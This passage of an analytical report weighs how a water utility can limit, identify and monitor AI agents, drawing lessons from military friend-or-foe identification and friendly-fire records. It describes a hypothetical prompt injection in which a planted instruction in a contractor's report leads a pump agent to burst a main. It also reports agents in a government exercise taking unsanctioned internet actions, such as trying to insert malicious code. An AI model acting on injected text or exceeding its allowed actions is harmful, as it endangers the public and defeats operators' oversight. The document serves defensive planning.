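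People can also gain access through agents. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners' concerns, a healthcare specialist describes how someone without access to patient records could get them by using an agent that a colleague with access had created.

An operator can forbid the worst combinations of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented company where an agent that can read the database can't also send external email or make web requests. If a task appears to need both, the system removes the outside connection. Rules like this cover only the combinations that someone has thought of, so the operator should also work backwards from each critical resource and list every file, person and agent that could change how that resource behaves.

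### What the allied agencies recommend

The principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 allow AI in operational technology under certain conditions. Operators should first consider whether an established technology would do the job. They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They should also set thresholds for returning to conventional or manual control. The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

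The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which covers agents built on language models, is stricter. It advises organisations to use these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards and testing mature, the agencies advise operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest dropping some low-value repetitive processes, which may be less risky than handing them to an agent.

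The two documents differ partly because they cover different technology. A predictive model that warns of a failing bearing fits within the December principles, while a language-model agent that adjusts the same machine would go against the May advice. The May guidance also has rules for high-stakes actions, which need approval from several agents and a person, so the agencies apparently expect some operators to go beyond low-risk tasks. Approval by several agents adds little if they all run on the same model and share its faults.

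Both documents base their limits on expert judgement rather than measured rates of harm, and the May guidance in particular leans towards accepting false foes. But an operator that wrongly keeps a good agent away from valuable work loses the benefit of that work, even when nothing visibly goes wrong.

### The cost of leaving useful agents out

Advocates of wider use point to the knowledge that utilities lose when experienced staff retire. Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* (2026) argues that hiring a replacement doesn't restore the judgement that kept a system stable overnight. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* (2026) also lists resilience and easier regulatory audits as benefits. Both articles are trade-press opinion rather than measured results, but the loss of expertise is a plausible concern.

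Much of this benefit doesn't require control of equipment. An agent can preserve a retiring engineer's knowledge by working on copied records. CISA and its partners give an invented example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. It could work towards both goals by reading data and advising staff. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* (2026), even Xylem Vue, a company that promotes agents for water management, describes systems in which people validate critical decisions.

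The case for direct action is strongest when waiting for approval is expensive. Suppose the water company's agent can correct a pressure fault immediately, while an on-call engineer takes 30 minutes to approve the correction, and each minute costs $1,000. Acting at once saves $30,000. Under the earlier assumptions, a good pump setting must be worth at least $106 to justify letting the agent act directly if harm occurs at the assumed rates. That threshold rises to $91,000 if an untrustworthy agent does harm at every opportunity. The $30,000 saving therefore justifies the permission under the first assumption but not under the second.

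If fixed limits reduce the worst loss a pump setting can cause from $2 million to $200,000, the worst-case requirement falls to about $9,100. Acting at once is then worthwhile on either assumption, provided the limits hold and still let the agent correct the fault.

Operators seem cautious about letting agents control machinery but rather careless about permissions. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) found that industrial deployment remained limited and that most manufacturing applications were supervisory, such as sequencing tasks and detecting faults. In offices, however, agents usually run with the access of whoever created them, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. An agent that a senior engineer creates to write weekly reports may be able to do everything the engineer can. The water industry is still working out its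 own advice. Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* (2026) announced that a guidebook on where to use agents and where to avoid them is due in January 2027.

### Placing the water company's five tasks

| Task | Starting position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log summaries | Works on copied data | The task needs no connection to the plant |
| Maintenance scheduling | Acts within fixed limits | The planner has weeks to reverse a change |
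| Server updates | Proposes changes | A faulty update can spread widely before anyone notices |
| Pump settings | Proposes changes | A bad setting can burst a main before anyone can react |
| Chlorine dosing | Reads live data | Nobody can undo the harm once people drink unsafe water |

The log summariser sends its summaries to staff and has no link to the internet or to other agents, so an instruction hidden in a log can't make it send data over the internet or pass instructions to another agent. The scheduling software accepts changes to at most four pumps a month and rejects any change to a pump that supplies a hospital. The scheduling agent can read the equipment database but can't edit it.

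For server updates, an engineer approves each proposal, and a separate tool installs the package on a spare server before it goes to the other servers. The tool has no network path to the dosing controllers, because a bad update that reached them could do as much harm as a bad chlorine dose.

The agent tests its proposed pump settings on a simulation, and an engineer then decides whether to use them. A conventional controller already keeps chlorine at its target, so the agent could add little by choosing the dose, but it can help by warning staff when readings look wrong. Staff should investigate its warnings but never treat the absence of a warning as proof that the water is safe.

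No task justifies giving an agent direct control. The May guidance would probably allow an agent to summarize logs and do limited scheduling, but not to set pumps or chlorine doses by itself.

### Widening access in stages

Both sets of allied guidance recommend introducing AI gradually. CISA and its partners would start on test equipment, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then test in the working plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would increase access in phases and reduce it again after failures. For pump settings, the water company could use four stages:

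1. The agent works on recorded readings in a test system.
2. It reads live data, and the company records the settings it would have chosen without sending them to the pumps.
3. It proposes settings, and an engineer approves or rejects each one.
4. It makes small changes within fixed limits.

Before each move, the company should have evidence from the same task, with the same model version, instructions and tools. It should also work out the worst loss at the new position and test the override while the agent is running. Each new permission should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a temporary trial can easily become permanent.

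Fixed limits also reduce the amount of testing needed. The company earlier needed 600,000 clean runs to show that harmful pump settings would cost less than $10 per action on average. At one setting every 15 minutes, that would take 17 years. If limits reduce the worst loss to $200,000, it needs 60,000 runs, which would take about 21 months. Those runs would mostly cover ordinary conditions, so the company would have to simulate pressure faults separately before letting the agent correct them alone.

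Access should be easier to reduce than to increase. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions only for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and revoking permissions automatically when an agent no longer meets their conditions. At the water company, any engineer on shift could move the agent back a stage, but moving it forward would require a review by the people responsible for safety.

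An agent waiting for a chance to do serious damage would pass through the first three stages without a fault. The company should therefore move to the fourth only if it could bear the greatest loss an untrustworthy agent could cause within the new limits before someone stopped it.

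## Checking which agent is acting

The limits on the water company's agents work only if its equipment can identify which agent sent a command. An intruder who can send changes in the scheduling agent's name can use that agent's allowance of four pumps a month. Air forces have faced a similar problem since the Second World War, when radar began to detect aircraft long before anyone could see whose they were.

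### Question and answer in the air

Identification, friend or foe (IFF) is the military name for the equipment and methods that classify a particular target. *Who Goes There* (1993), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the Mark XII, which US aircraft and ships used at the time. When a radar detects an aircraft, an interrogator sends a radio query toward it. A transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply, and the interrogator uses the direction of the beam to work out which aircraft answered.

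An enemy can easily copy a fixed signal, so the Mark XII has an encrypted mode. Its query carries up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, and the transponder ignores invalid queries so that an enemy can't locate friendly aircraft by sending its own. The reply starts after one of 16 possible delays. If only one delay is right for each query, an enemy who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of passing one query and a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing three in a row.

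Encryption doesn't stop an enemy from recording a genuine signal and sending it again, so the keys have to change. Crews using Mark XII, a military system for identifying friendly aircraft, loaded new keys by hand from printed sheets. Its planned successor, Mark XV, would have changed its codes automatically, perhaps every second, so that a recording would be out of date before anyone could use it. This would have required thousands of transponders to keep the same time. The US military cancelled the project in 1990 because of its cost and complexity.

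Security measures also fail when people find them burdensome or dangerous. Some army units in Europe found the keys so troublesome to handle that their training suffered. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched off their transponders over enemy territory in Vietnam because they feared a query would give them away.

### Why silence does not prove an enemy

Question-and-answer IFF is a form of cooperative identification, meaning the target takes part. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much harder to interpret, because the aircraft could be hostile, neutral, or a friend whose transponder is missing, broken or switched off. Cooperative systems are also of little use until nearly every friendly aircraft has one.

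Noncooperative identification looks for positive signs of an enemy without the target's help. For instance, radar operators can recognise a jet engine by the way its spinning blades alter the echo. But different aircraft may use the same engine, and in the 1991 Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side and used the same Soviet tanks as Iraq. The US armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough and they would have to combine several.

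Whether evidence of a friend or evidence of an enemy helps more depends on what the defenders assume at the start. The crew of an aircraft carrier treats an unknown aircraft as hostile, so a returning pilot has to prove that he is a friend. An interceptor pilot who must not fire without evidence of an enemy gains little from another way to recognise friends. An operator of AI agents is in both positions. Its equipment should refuse commands from unknown senders, so an agent has to prove who it is. But the operator needs evidence that something is wrong to suspend an agent already at work.

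### Four checks for an AI agent

The operator first gives each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents and their approved roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents instead. If an engineer does this, the logs record the agent's actions as hers.

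An agent needs a way to prove its identity. Many agents use bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. NIST points out that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer method ties the token to a private key, which the agent uses to sign its requests but never sends. Someone who copies only the token then can't use it. The allied agencies also recommend that both sides of every connection prove who they are, so that an agent can ignore queries from impostors.

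The third check is whose authority the agent is acting on. Suppose the water company's shift supervisor allows an agent to adjust 12 pumps until 6 a.m., and the agent lets a sub-agent adjust one of them for ten minutes. The record should show both grants and when they expire, and the second should never allow more than the first. If there is a gap in this chain, operators can lose track of whose authority the sub-agent is acting on, much as radar crews who watched an aircraft take off from an enemy airfield can lose track of whose it is when it flies behind a mountain.

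Finally, the operator confirms which model is running. This is the least developed of the four checks. A credential usually belongs to the program that calls the model, so it can keep working after the developer replaces the model. Some identity software can examine a program before issuing it a credential, a step called workload attestation. If the water company runs the model on its own machines, it could extend this check to a digital fingerprint of the model file. If the developer hosts the model, the company has to rely on the version name the developer reports. The company could also ask the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers, but answers can vary even when the model stays the same, so a small change would be weak evidence of a replacement.

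### NIST's work and the main standards

NIST has not yet produced a practical guide to agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments, and a draft project description had not yet been published.

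Much of the technology already exists, because other software has needed to prove its identity for years.

| Standard | What it does | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | In use |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens that grant limited access | In use |
| OpenID Connect | Adds proof of who logged in to OAuth | In use |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a private key | Available |
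| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes permissions in more detail than ordinary tokens | Available |
| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the limits on a task from one agent to the next | Emerging |
| FIDO's work on agents | Would link an agent's credential to its user | Early |

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of these standards, told NIST in March that current practice with AI frequently violates basic security principles. The foundation has an interest in wider adoption of its standard, but NIST's complaints about shared passwords and exposed keys support the claim.

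Utilities will probably have to adapt whatever NIST produces. None of the three uses Booth and colleagues suggested for the project involves industrial equipment, and the project will at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. Many older controllers can't check a cryptographic credential. The water company could put a gateway in front of them to check credentials, provided no command can reach the controllers by another route.

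### What a valid credential leaves open

An air force can treat a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply as a sign that an aircraft is friendly. It has other reasons to trust its pilots, but an operator can't assume that an AI agent is trustworthy. A credential shows which agent is acting and on whose authority, but a misaligned agent has the same credential as an aligned one, and a hijacked agent keeps its credential.

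Trustworthy and untrustworthy agents are therefore about equally likely to present a valid credential, so after seeing one, the water company still estimates a 4.3 per cent chance that its agent is untrustworthy. The check does greatly reduce the danger from impostors, although someone who steals the private key can still pass it.

An agent can cause trouble without pretending to be anyone else. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public software project. Checking the agents' identities would not have prevented these actions, and the agents didn't have to escape their test environment, because it allowed them to do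 more than the institute intended.

The operator therefore also needs evidence from the agent's behaviour. This resembles noncooperative identification and has similar weaknesses. An intruder can use the same commercial model as the water company, so a familiar style of working may identify the model without showing whose instructions it is following. The command itself and its effect on the plant are more likely to provide useful signs, so someone or something has to watch the agent as it works.

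### A harmful command from the right agent

Suppose the water company has moved its pump agent to the fourth stage, where it makes small changes within fixed limits. At 2 a.m. the agent raises a pump's speed by 4 per cent. The gateway confirms that the agent is in the registry and holds the right key, that the supervisor's grant lasts until 6 a.m., and that the model version is approved. The gateway passes the command on, and an old main bursts.

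The agent had read a contractor's report in which an outsider had planted a false instruction to raise the pressure for a flushing job. The gateway's record would look the same if the agent had misread a genuine report or had been trying to burst the main. The fixed limits hold the loss to $200,000, but a stricter identity check would not have prevented that loss.

Other evidence might have done so. Demand is low at 2 a.m., the pressure in that district was already high, and the maintenance schedule listed no flushing job. A rule that compared the command with any of these facts could have held it for an engineer to review.

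Afterwards, the identity records still show which agent sent the command, which version it was running and who had authorised it. If each task has its own credential, the company can revoke that agent's credential without stopping the other four tasks. The records don't show whether other agents were affected, and some may have read the same report.

### A harmless agent with an expired credential

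On another night, the server that renews the agent's credential is down for maintenance, so the credential expires. A pump then fails and the pressure drops. The agent sends the right correction, but the gateway refuses it, and the agent tries again every ten seconds. After two minutes, the control room's screen shows 12 unauthorised commands to the pumps. The staff take this for an attack and disconnect the agent.

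In this case of a false foe, an engineer takes 30 minutes to correct the pressure by hand, which costs $30,000 at $1,000 a minute. The gateway was right to refuse the commands, because an expired token might have come from a thief who found it in an old log. The mistake was to treat the agent as hostile because it had failed to prove it was friendly. The company could avoid this mistake by having the gateway report why it refused a command.

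| Result of the check | Possible explanations | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Expired, but the sender proves it holds the agent's key | Failed renewal, wrong clock | Hold the command and call an engineer |
| Expired, with no proof of the key | Failed renewal, or a thief with an old token | Hold the command and trace where it came from |
| Key not in the registry | Forgotten trial, unregistered agent, intruder | Refuse the command and investigate |
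| Credential that the company has revoked | Suspended agent still running, or a thief | Refuse the command and treat it as a likely attack |

In the first case, the engineer can check the proposed setting and enter it personally, without waiting for the renewal server. The agent should also stop and alert someone after its first refusal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person whenever a situation is uncertain.

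Choosing how long a credential lasts involves the same trade-off between the two errors. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails. A credential that lasts an hour needs 8,760 renewals a year, so the company should expect about one failure a year, and a thief could use a stolen credential for up to an hour. A five-minute credential would limit the thief to five minutes but raise the expected number of failures to about ten a year. Renewing the one-hour credential after 30 minutes would double the number of renewals, but it would give staff half an hour to fix a failure before the agent lost access.

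## What military records show about the two errors

The control-room staff who disconnected a harmless agent over an expired credential made the kind of mistake that soldiers call friendly fire, or fratricide. Armed forces have investigated these mistakes for decades, and their records are the longest body of evidence on how people come to attack their own side and on the drawbacks of preventing such attacks. The records contain much less about the opposite error, letting an enemy pass as a friend.

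### How common friendly fire is

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. This share seemed extraordinary because military writers usually put it at about 2 per cent, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that their figure was almost certainly too low. In a few earlier campaigns, investigators had examined casualties closely enough to work out whose weapons had hit them, and every one of these surveys found a share much higher than 2 per cent.

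| Survey | Deaths examined | Share caused by friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| One US battalion, New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 15% |
| Autopsies from the Bougainville survey | 91 | 24% |
| Autopsies from Vietnam, 1967–68 | 500 | At least 10% |
| All US forces, Gulf War, 1991 | 148 | 24% |

The Vietnam figure is a minimum, because it counts only wounds from four types of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the historical range at 10 to 20 per cent of deaths and injuries. The Gulf War was therefore at the high end, but less unusual than it first appeared.

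Friendly fire's share of deaths also depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. Iraqi forces killed few allied soldiers, which raised the share. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, cite an estimate that friendly fire caused nearly 80 per cent of British casualties in the same war. The 35 American deaths from friendly fire equal well under 1 per cent of the 20,000 or more Iraqis killed.

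None of these figures is a false-foe rate, which would be the share of all the friends troops met that they attacked. To calculate it, someone would have to count the times that troops met a friend and held their fire. A utility can easily confuse the same two measures. Suppose the water company stops ten agent actions in a year and finds that eight were harmless, so 80 per cent of its interventions were mistakes. If its agents attempted 100,000 harmless actions that year, the false-foe rate was only 0.008 per cent.

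### Why the counts are unreliable

In most battles nobody knows who fired which shot. Off Guadalcanal in 1942, though, American ships loaded some shells with dye so that each could tell its own splashes from the others'. After one night battle, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits marked with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser. In the Gulf War, only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace, and investigators again found more friendly fire than they had suspected. Part of the apparent rise in friendly fire since earlier wars may reflect better detection.

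People also have reasons to keep quiet, because a full inquiry can end a career. In 1758 two detachments of the British Army, one of them under George Washington, fired on each other in fog and killed between 13 and 40 men. Washington left the circumstances out of the report he wrote the next day. He first wrote about them almost 30 years later, when he blamed the other colonel's men for the first shot.

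False friends are harder still to count. If a pilot lets an enemy aircraft go and it later kills someone, the death usually goes into the records as an ordinary loss to enemy action. After the Gulf War, some people alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that it then shot down an American jet. The Department of Defense thought a missile fired from the ground was the more likely cause. Similarly, a utility will probably hear about every useful agent it wrongly stops, because staff will complain, but it may blame wear for a pump failure that an agent caused.

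### Misidentification is often the last mistake

The US Army sorted 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause. All involved direct fire, such as tank or rifle fire at a target in view. The Army attributed 45 per cent to poor coordination, 26 per cent to misidentification and 19 per cent to inexperience, and could not explain the other 10 per cent.

These percentages simplify the events. In France in July 1944, the leader of eight American tanks turned right at a junction instead of left and approached an American anti-tank unit from the German side. The unit expected no friendly tanks on that road and destroyed the first tank. At 400 yards the unit's crews recognised their mistake and stopped firing, but the tanks kept shooting, and one hit an American vehicle from 15 yards away. An analyst could blame navigation, communication, identification or discipline, and correcting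 almost any of them might have prevented the deaths.

Exercises at the Army's National Training Center, where lasers replace bullets, give a clearer record. Analysts studied 83 of these mock battles and examined 18 cases of friendly fire. Half would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was. Preventing another third would have required knowing where individual vehicles were. In the remaining sixth, friends and enemies were close together, and only an identification device would have been sure to prevent the error.

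Two remedies can also prevent the same incidents. In one computer simulation, friendly fire disappeared when troops had perfect knowledge of where everyone was, and it also disappeared when they had perfect identification instead. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that supporters of each approach could truthfully claim to prevent 75 per cent of incidents, but the two figures cannot be added together because they include some of the same incidents. An operator should therefore ask how many incidents a new safeguard would prevent that existing safeguards would miss.

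The pattern of friendly fire changes from war to war. Armed Forces Journal's *Fix combat ID* (2010) reports that 67 per cent of friendly-fire incidents in the 1991 Gulf War involved ground vehicles firing on other ground vehicles. In the later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, attacks from the air caused 58 per cent of friendly-fire casualties. The first figure counts incidents and the second counts casualties, so they are not strictly comparable, and both authors worked for a company that sells identification equipment. But the shift is large enough that it would be unwise to use the causes recorded in one war to plan for another, and even less wise to use them to plan for a water company.

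### The curve of total losses

Precautions against friendly fire can also get people killed. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with a curve of total losses, which fall at first and then rise as precautions tighten. With no precautions, many soldiers die from friendly fire. Stricter rules reduce those deaths, but they also make soldiers hesitate more, so the enemy kills more of them.

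The Office sketched the curve without fitting it to data, and neither axis has numbers. The Defense Science Board drew a similar one, with rules of engagement running from never firing to firing at everything, and noted that no commander can see such a curve during a battle. The sketch is still useful for showing that total losses are lowest where a slightly stricter rule would lose as many lives to enemy action as it saved from friendly fire, and that some friendly fire usually remains at that point.

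Infantry officers have applied this reasoning to their own artillery. Shells falling just ahead of an attack keep the defenders' heads down, but some land on the attackers. One officer who served in Vietnam would accept up to 5 per cent casualties from his own side's shells. He expected the enemy to inflict another 5 per cent, for a total of 10 per cent. If the barrage lifted early, he expected the enemy to inflict 15 per cent. These figures were rules of thumb, not measurements, and an operator's estimates may be no better.

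Better identification lowers the whole curve. According to the Defense Science Board, it also lets a commander fight more freely, which reduces losses to the enemy. Friendly fire may then fall by less than expected, because the commander uses part of the improvement to take more risks. Similarly, if better monitoring persuades the water company to let its agent correct pressure faults, the number of incidents involving the agent might not fall, even though customers lose water less often.

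How quickly stricter rules become harmful depends on the situation. In the Gulf War, the allies controlled the air so completely that their pilots could follow very restrictive rules, and friendly fire destroyed none of their aircraft. The water company can be similarly strict about chlorine, because a conventional controller sets the dose and suspending the agent costs almost nothing. Suspending the agent during a pressure fault could cost much more, because the fault costs $1,000 a minute.

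### What to presume about an unknown aircraft

Rules of engagement tell soldiers what to assume when they can't identify a target. Carrier crews assume it is hostile because a single attacker could disable a ship that holds dozens of aircraft and their crews. This assumption is also practical because an aircraft heading for the carrier is easy to recognise as a possible threat.

Under NATO's plans for defending Western Europe, pilots would have presumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had evidence that it was hostile, whereas a carrier's defenders presume that it is hostile. Shooting down a friend would have been as bad as it is near a carrier, but letting an enemy through one layer of defense would have mattered much less. The intruder would have had to pass interceptors, a belt of missiles, more fighters, and finally the guns or short-range missiles around its target.

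Suppose three layers of defence remain behind a pilot and each stops 70 per cent of the enemies that reach it. If the layers fail independently, an enemy the pilot lets pass has a 2.7 per cent chance of reaching its target (0.3³). But if all three rely on the same faulty radar picture, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent.

The water company can sort its agents' commands in the same way. The planner has weeks to reverse an odd change to the maintenance schedule, so the company can presume that the change is harmless and look into it later. If a command could send unsafe water to customers, little could prevent the harm once the command runs, so the company should hold it until someone has shown that it is safe.

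### Danger, distance and recent attacks

Soldiers don't always apply the presumption they were taught. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a soldier who feels safe waits until he is nearly certain that a target is hostile, but one who feels in grave danger may fire unless he has strong evidence that it is friendly. Tank crews often feel this pressure, because the tank that shoots first has a substantial advantage.

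In exercises, friendly fire became less likely at shorter ranges, where targets are easier to recognise, but it became common again at very short range, where fighting is so confused and frightening that the better view doesn't help enough. In air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, because a jet was already very close by the time they could engage it. Long-range weapons make identification harder but can give the crew more time to think.

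Recent experience also changes judgement. In training, air-defence crews were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if "hostile" aircraft had just attacked them, though nobody had taught them to do this. Control-room staff could easily react the same way after a real incident with an agent, and suspend harmless agents on evidence they would have ignored before it.

### Cases from 1988 to 2024

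On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the aircraft was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. The captain ordered two missiles fired when the airliner was nine miles away.

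The identification signal was also consistent with an airliner. Snopes notes that every console showed Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, but the crew remembered seeing the military Mode II. The crew called the aircraft seven times on emergency frequencies and took its silence as a sign of hostility. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline pilot was most likely to answer. In effect, they required the pilots to prove that the aircraft was harmless without giving them a good chance to do so. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says that the crew of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the launch.

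Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that stress might have played a major part in the incident. The first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe initially announced that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour. A utility investigating an alarm should therefore check the recorded data before relying on what the staff remember.

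In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998) that the pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. The pilots expected no friendly aircraft there, and the helicopters were sending a code meant for flights outside the zone.

The shootdown involved a failure of coordination as well as eyesight. An AWACS radar aircraft was overhead to warn and direct the allied aircraft. The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* describes friendly symbols and intermittent identification replies on the AWACS crew's screens. U.S. Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* quotes a New York Times report that the controllers failed to warn the pilots. The allies had much of the information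 they needed, but it didn't reach the people deciding whether to fire.

Automation was a factor in two Patriot missile incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classed the aircraft as a missile homing in on radar, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew thought they were the target and had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little outside information. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

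In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. American forces in the area had been shooting down drones and a cruise missile launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. Crews are quickest to treat an unknown aircraft as hostile when a carrier is present, the danger is real and attacks are recent, as was the case here.

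Cases like these show how mistakes happen but not how often, since inquiries seldom examine decisions that turned out well. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one such decision from the Gulf War. An American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. The unit had heard by radio that all friendly forces were behind it. One gunner noticed that the vehicles' wheels glowed in his thermal sight, as those of American infantry vehicles do, and called out to hold fire on what turned out to be American scouts who had lost their way.

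### Experiments with imperfect identification aids

Experimenters can count the decisions that inquiries miss. In late 2002, 12 US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets on an army range in Maryland. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly targets, with different camouflage. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. In some runs they also had an identification aid, which played the word "friend" or "unknown" when they pressed a switch to query a target. The aid never gave "friend" for an enemy target, but one version gave it for only three of the five friendly targets. The soldiers knew which version they had.

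| Light through the goggles | Friends shot at with no aid | With an aid that recognised 60% of friends | With an aid that recognised every friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 0% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 0% |

The aid reduced false foes without measurably increasing false friends, as better evidence should. The soldiers missed roughly one enemy in ten with or without it, and it didn't slow them down.

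However, the imperfect aid protected only some of the friends. In the darkest condition it answered "unknown" for 24 friendly targets, and the soldiers shot at 17 friends. If they held fire whenever they heard "friend", they shot at 71 per cent of the friends it failed to recognise, about the same share as with no aid. A utility's own agents are in the same position if they are missing from its registry and staff treat every unregistered agent as an intruder.

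Bryant and Smith tested two aids in a computer simulation with 24 volunteers, who were mostly research staff and students rather than soldiers. One aid was a device on the rifle that lit up when the volunteer queried a friend, and the other was a handheld map of friendly positions. With either aid, volunteers shot a significantly larger share of the enemies and a significantly smaller share of the friends. Neither aid did significantly better than the other.

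In a second experiment with 24 volunteers, Bryant and Smith made the map ten seconds out of date. The volunteers still shot more than 90 per cent of enemies, but they shot many more friends, even when they knew about the delay. This was probably because a friend who had walked away from his dot looked like someone with no dot. When the map became current again, the mistakes fell to their earlier level. Any check that compares an agent's commands with a water company's maintenance schedule could fail in the same way. If the schedule is an hour old, a legitimate flushing job can look like an attack.

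Bryant and Smith also separated how well people can tell friends from enemies from how readily they shoot. Someone of a given ability might shoot 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends. By shooting more readily, the same person might shoot 98 per cent of enemies but also 50 per cent of friends. The delayed map made the volunteers shoot more readily, with no significant change in their ability, although the group was too small to rule out a modest change. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which the uniforms and behaviour of some figures were made less reliable as clues. This also changed how readily people fired, but not how well they told friends from enemies. Poor information can therefore change how readily an operator fires without anyone deciding that it should.

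People may also trust a bad aid too much. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) gave students an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The students relied on it too heavily more often than they ignored it, even when it was quite unreliable. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a dissertation, notes that earlier reviews put the threshold below which aids do harm at about 70 per cent reliability, but argues that the figure depends on the task and the type of error. The live-fire results support this argument, since an aid that recognised only 60 per cent of friends still helped. That aid made only one kind of mistake, and the soldiers knew about it.

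These experiments probably overstate how often anyone should intervene against an AI agent. Enemies made up half of the targets in Bryant and Smith's simulation and two-thirds on the army range, whereas the water company expects about one harmful action in 10,000. Bryant and Smith also told their volunteers that any enemy who got past might attack an orphanage, which encouraged them to shoot.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

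The water company can act on weaker evidence than a gunner should, because an operator can usually restart a suspended agent but a gunner can't take back a missile. Naval commanders have occasionally found a reversible step to take before attacking. During a night battle in 1943, the commander of the American cruiser *Montpelier* doubted the identity of a target he had orders to attack. He aimed the first salvo to miss and listened to the radio for two minutes. Nobody complained, so he fired at the target, which turned out to be an American destroyer. It escaped damage only because its crew called for a ceasefire. Holding an agent's command for two minutes is a similar precaution and has the same weakness, because silence from the maintenance team doesn't prove that the command is right or wrong.

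The harm from a suspension can also be permanent. If pressure falls while the pump agent is off, restarting the agent won't undo the damage to a hospital that lost water. The company should count a suspension as reversible only if something else can do the agent's work while it is suspended.

Copies of one AI model can also fail together in a way that soldiers seldom do. The same flaw may lead each copy to make the same mistake in the same situation, even if the copies have no contact with each other. When panic spreads among soldiers, they are usually reacting to each other. In July 1943, one machine-gunner off Sicily fired on American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers. The ships and troops around him reacted to the firing by joining in, and they shot down 23 of the 144 transports.

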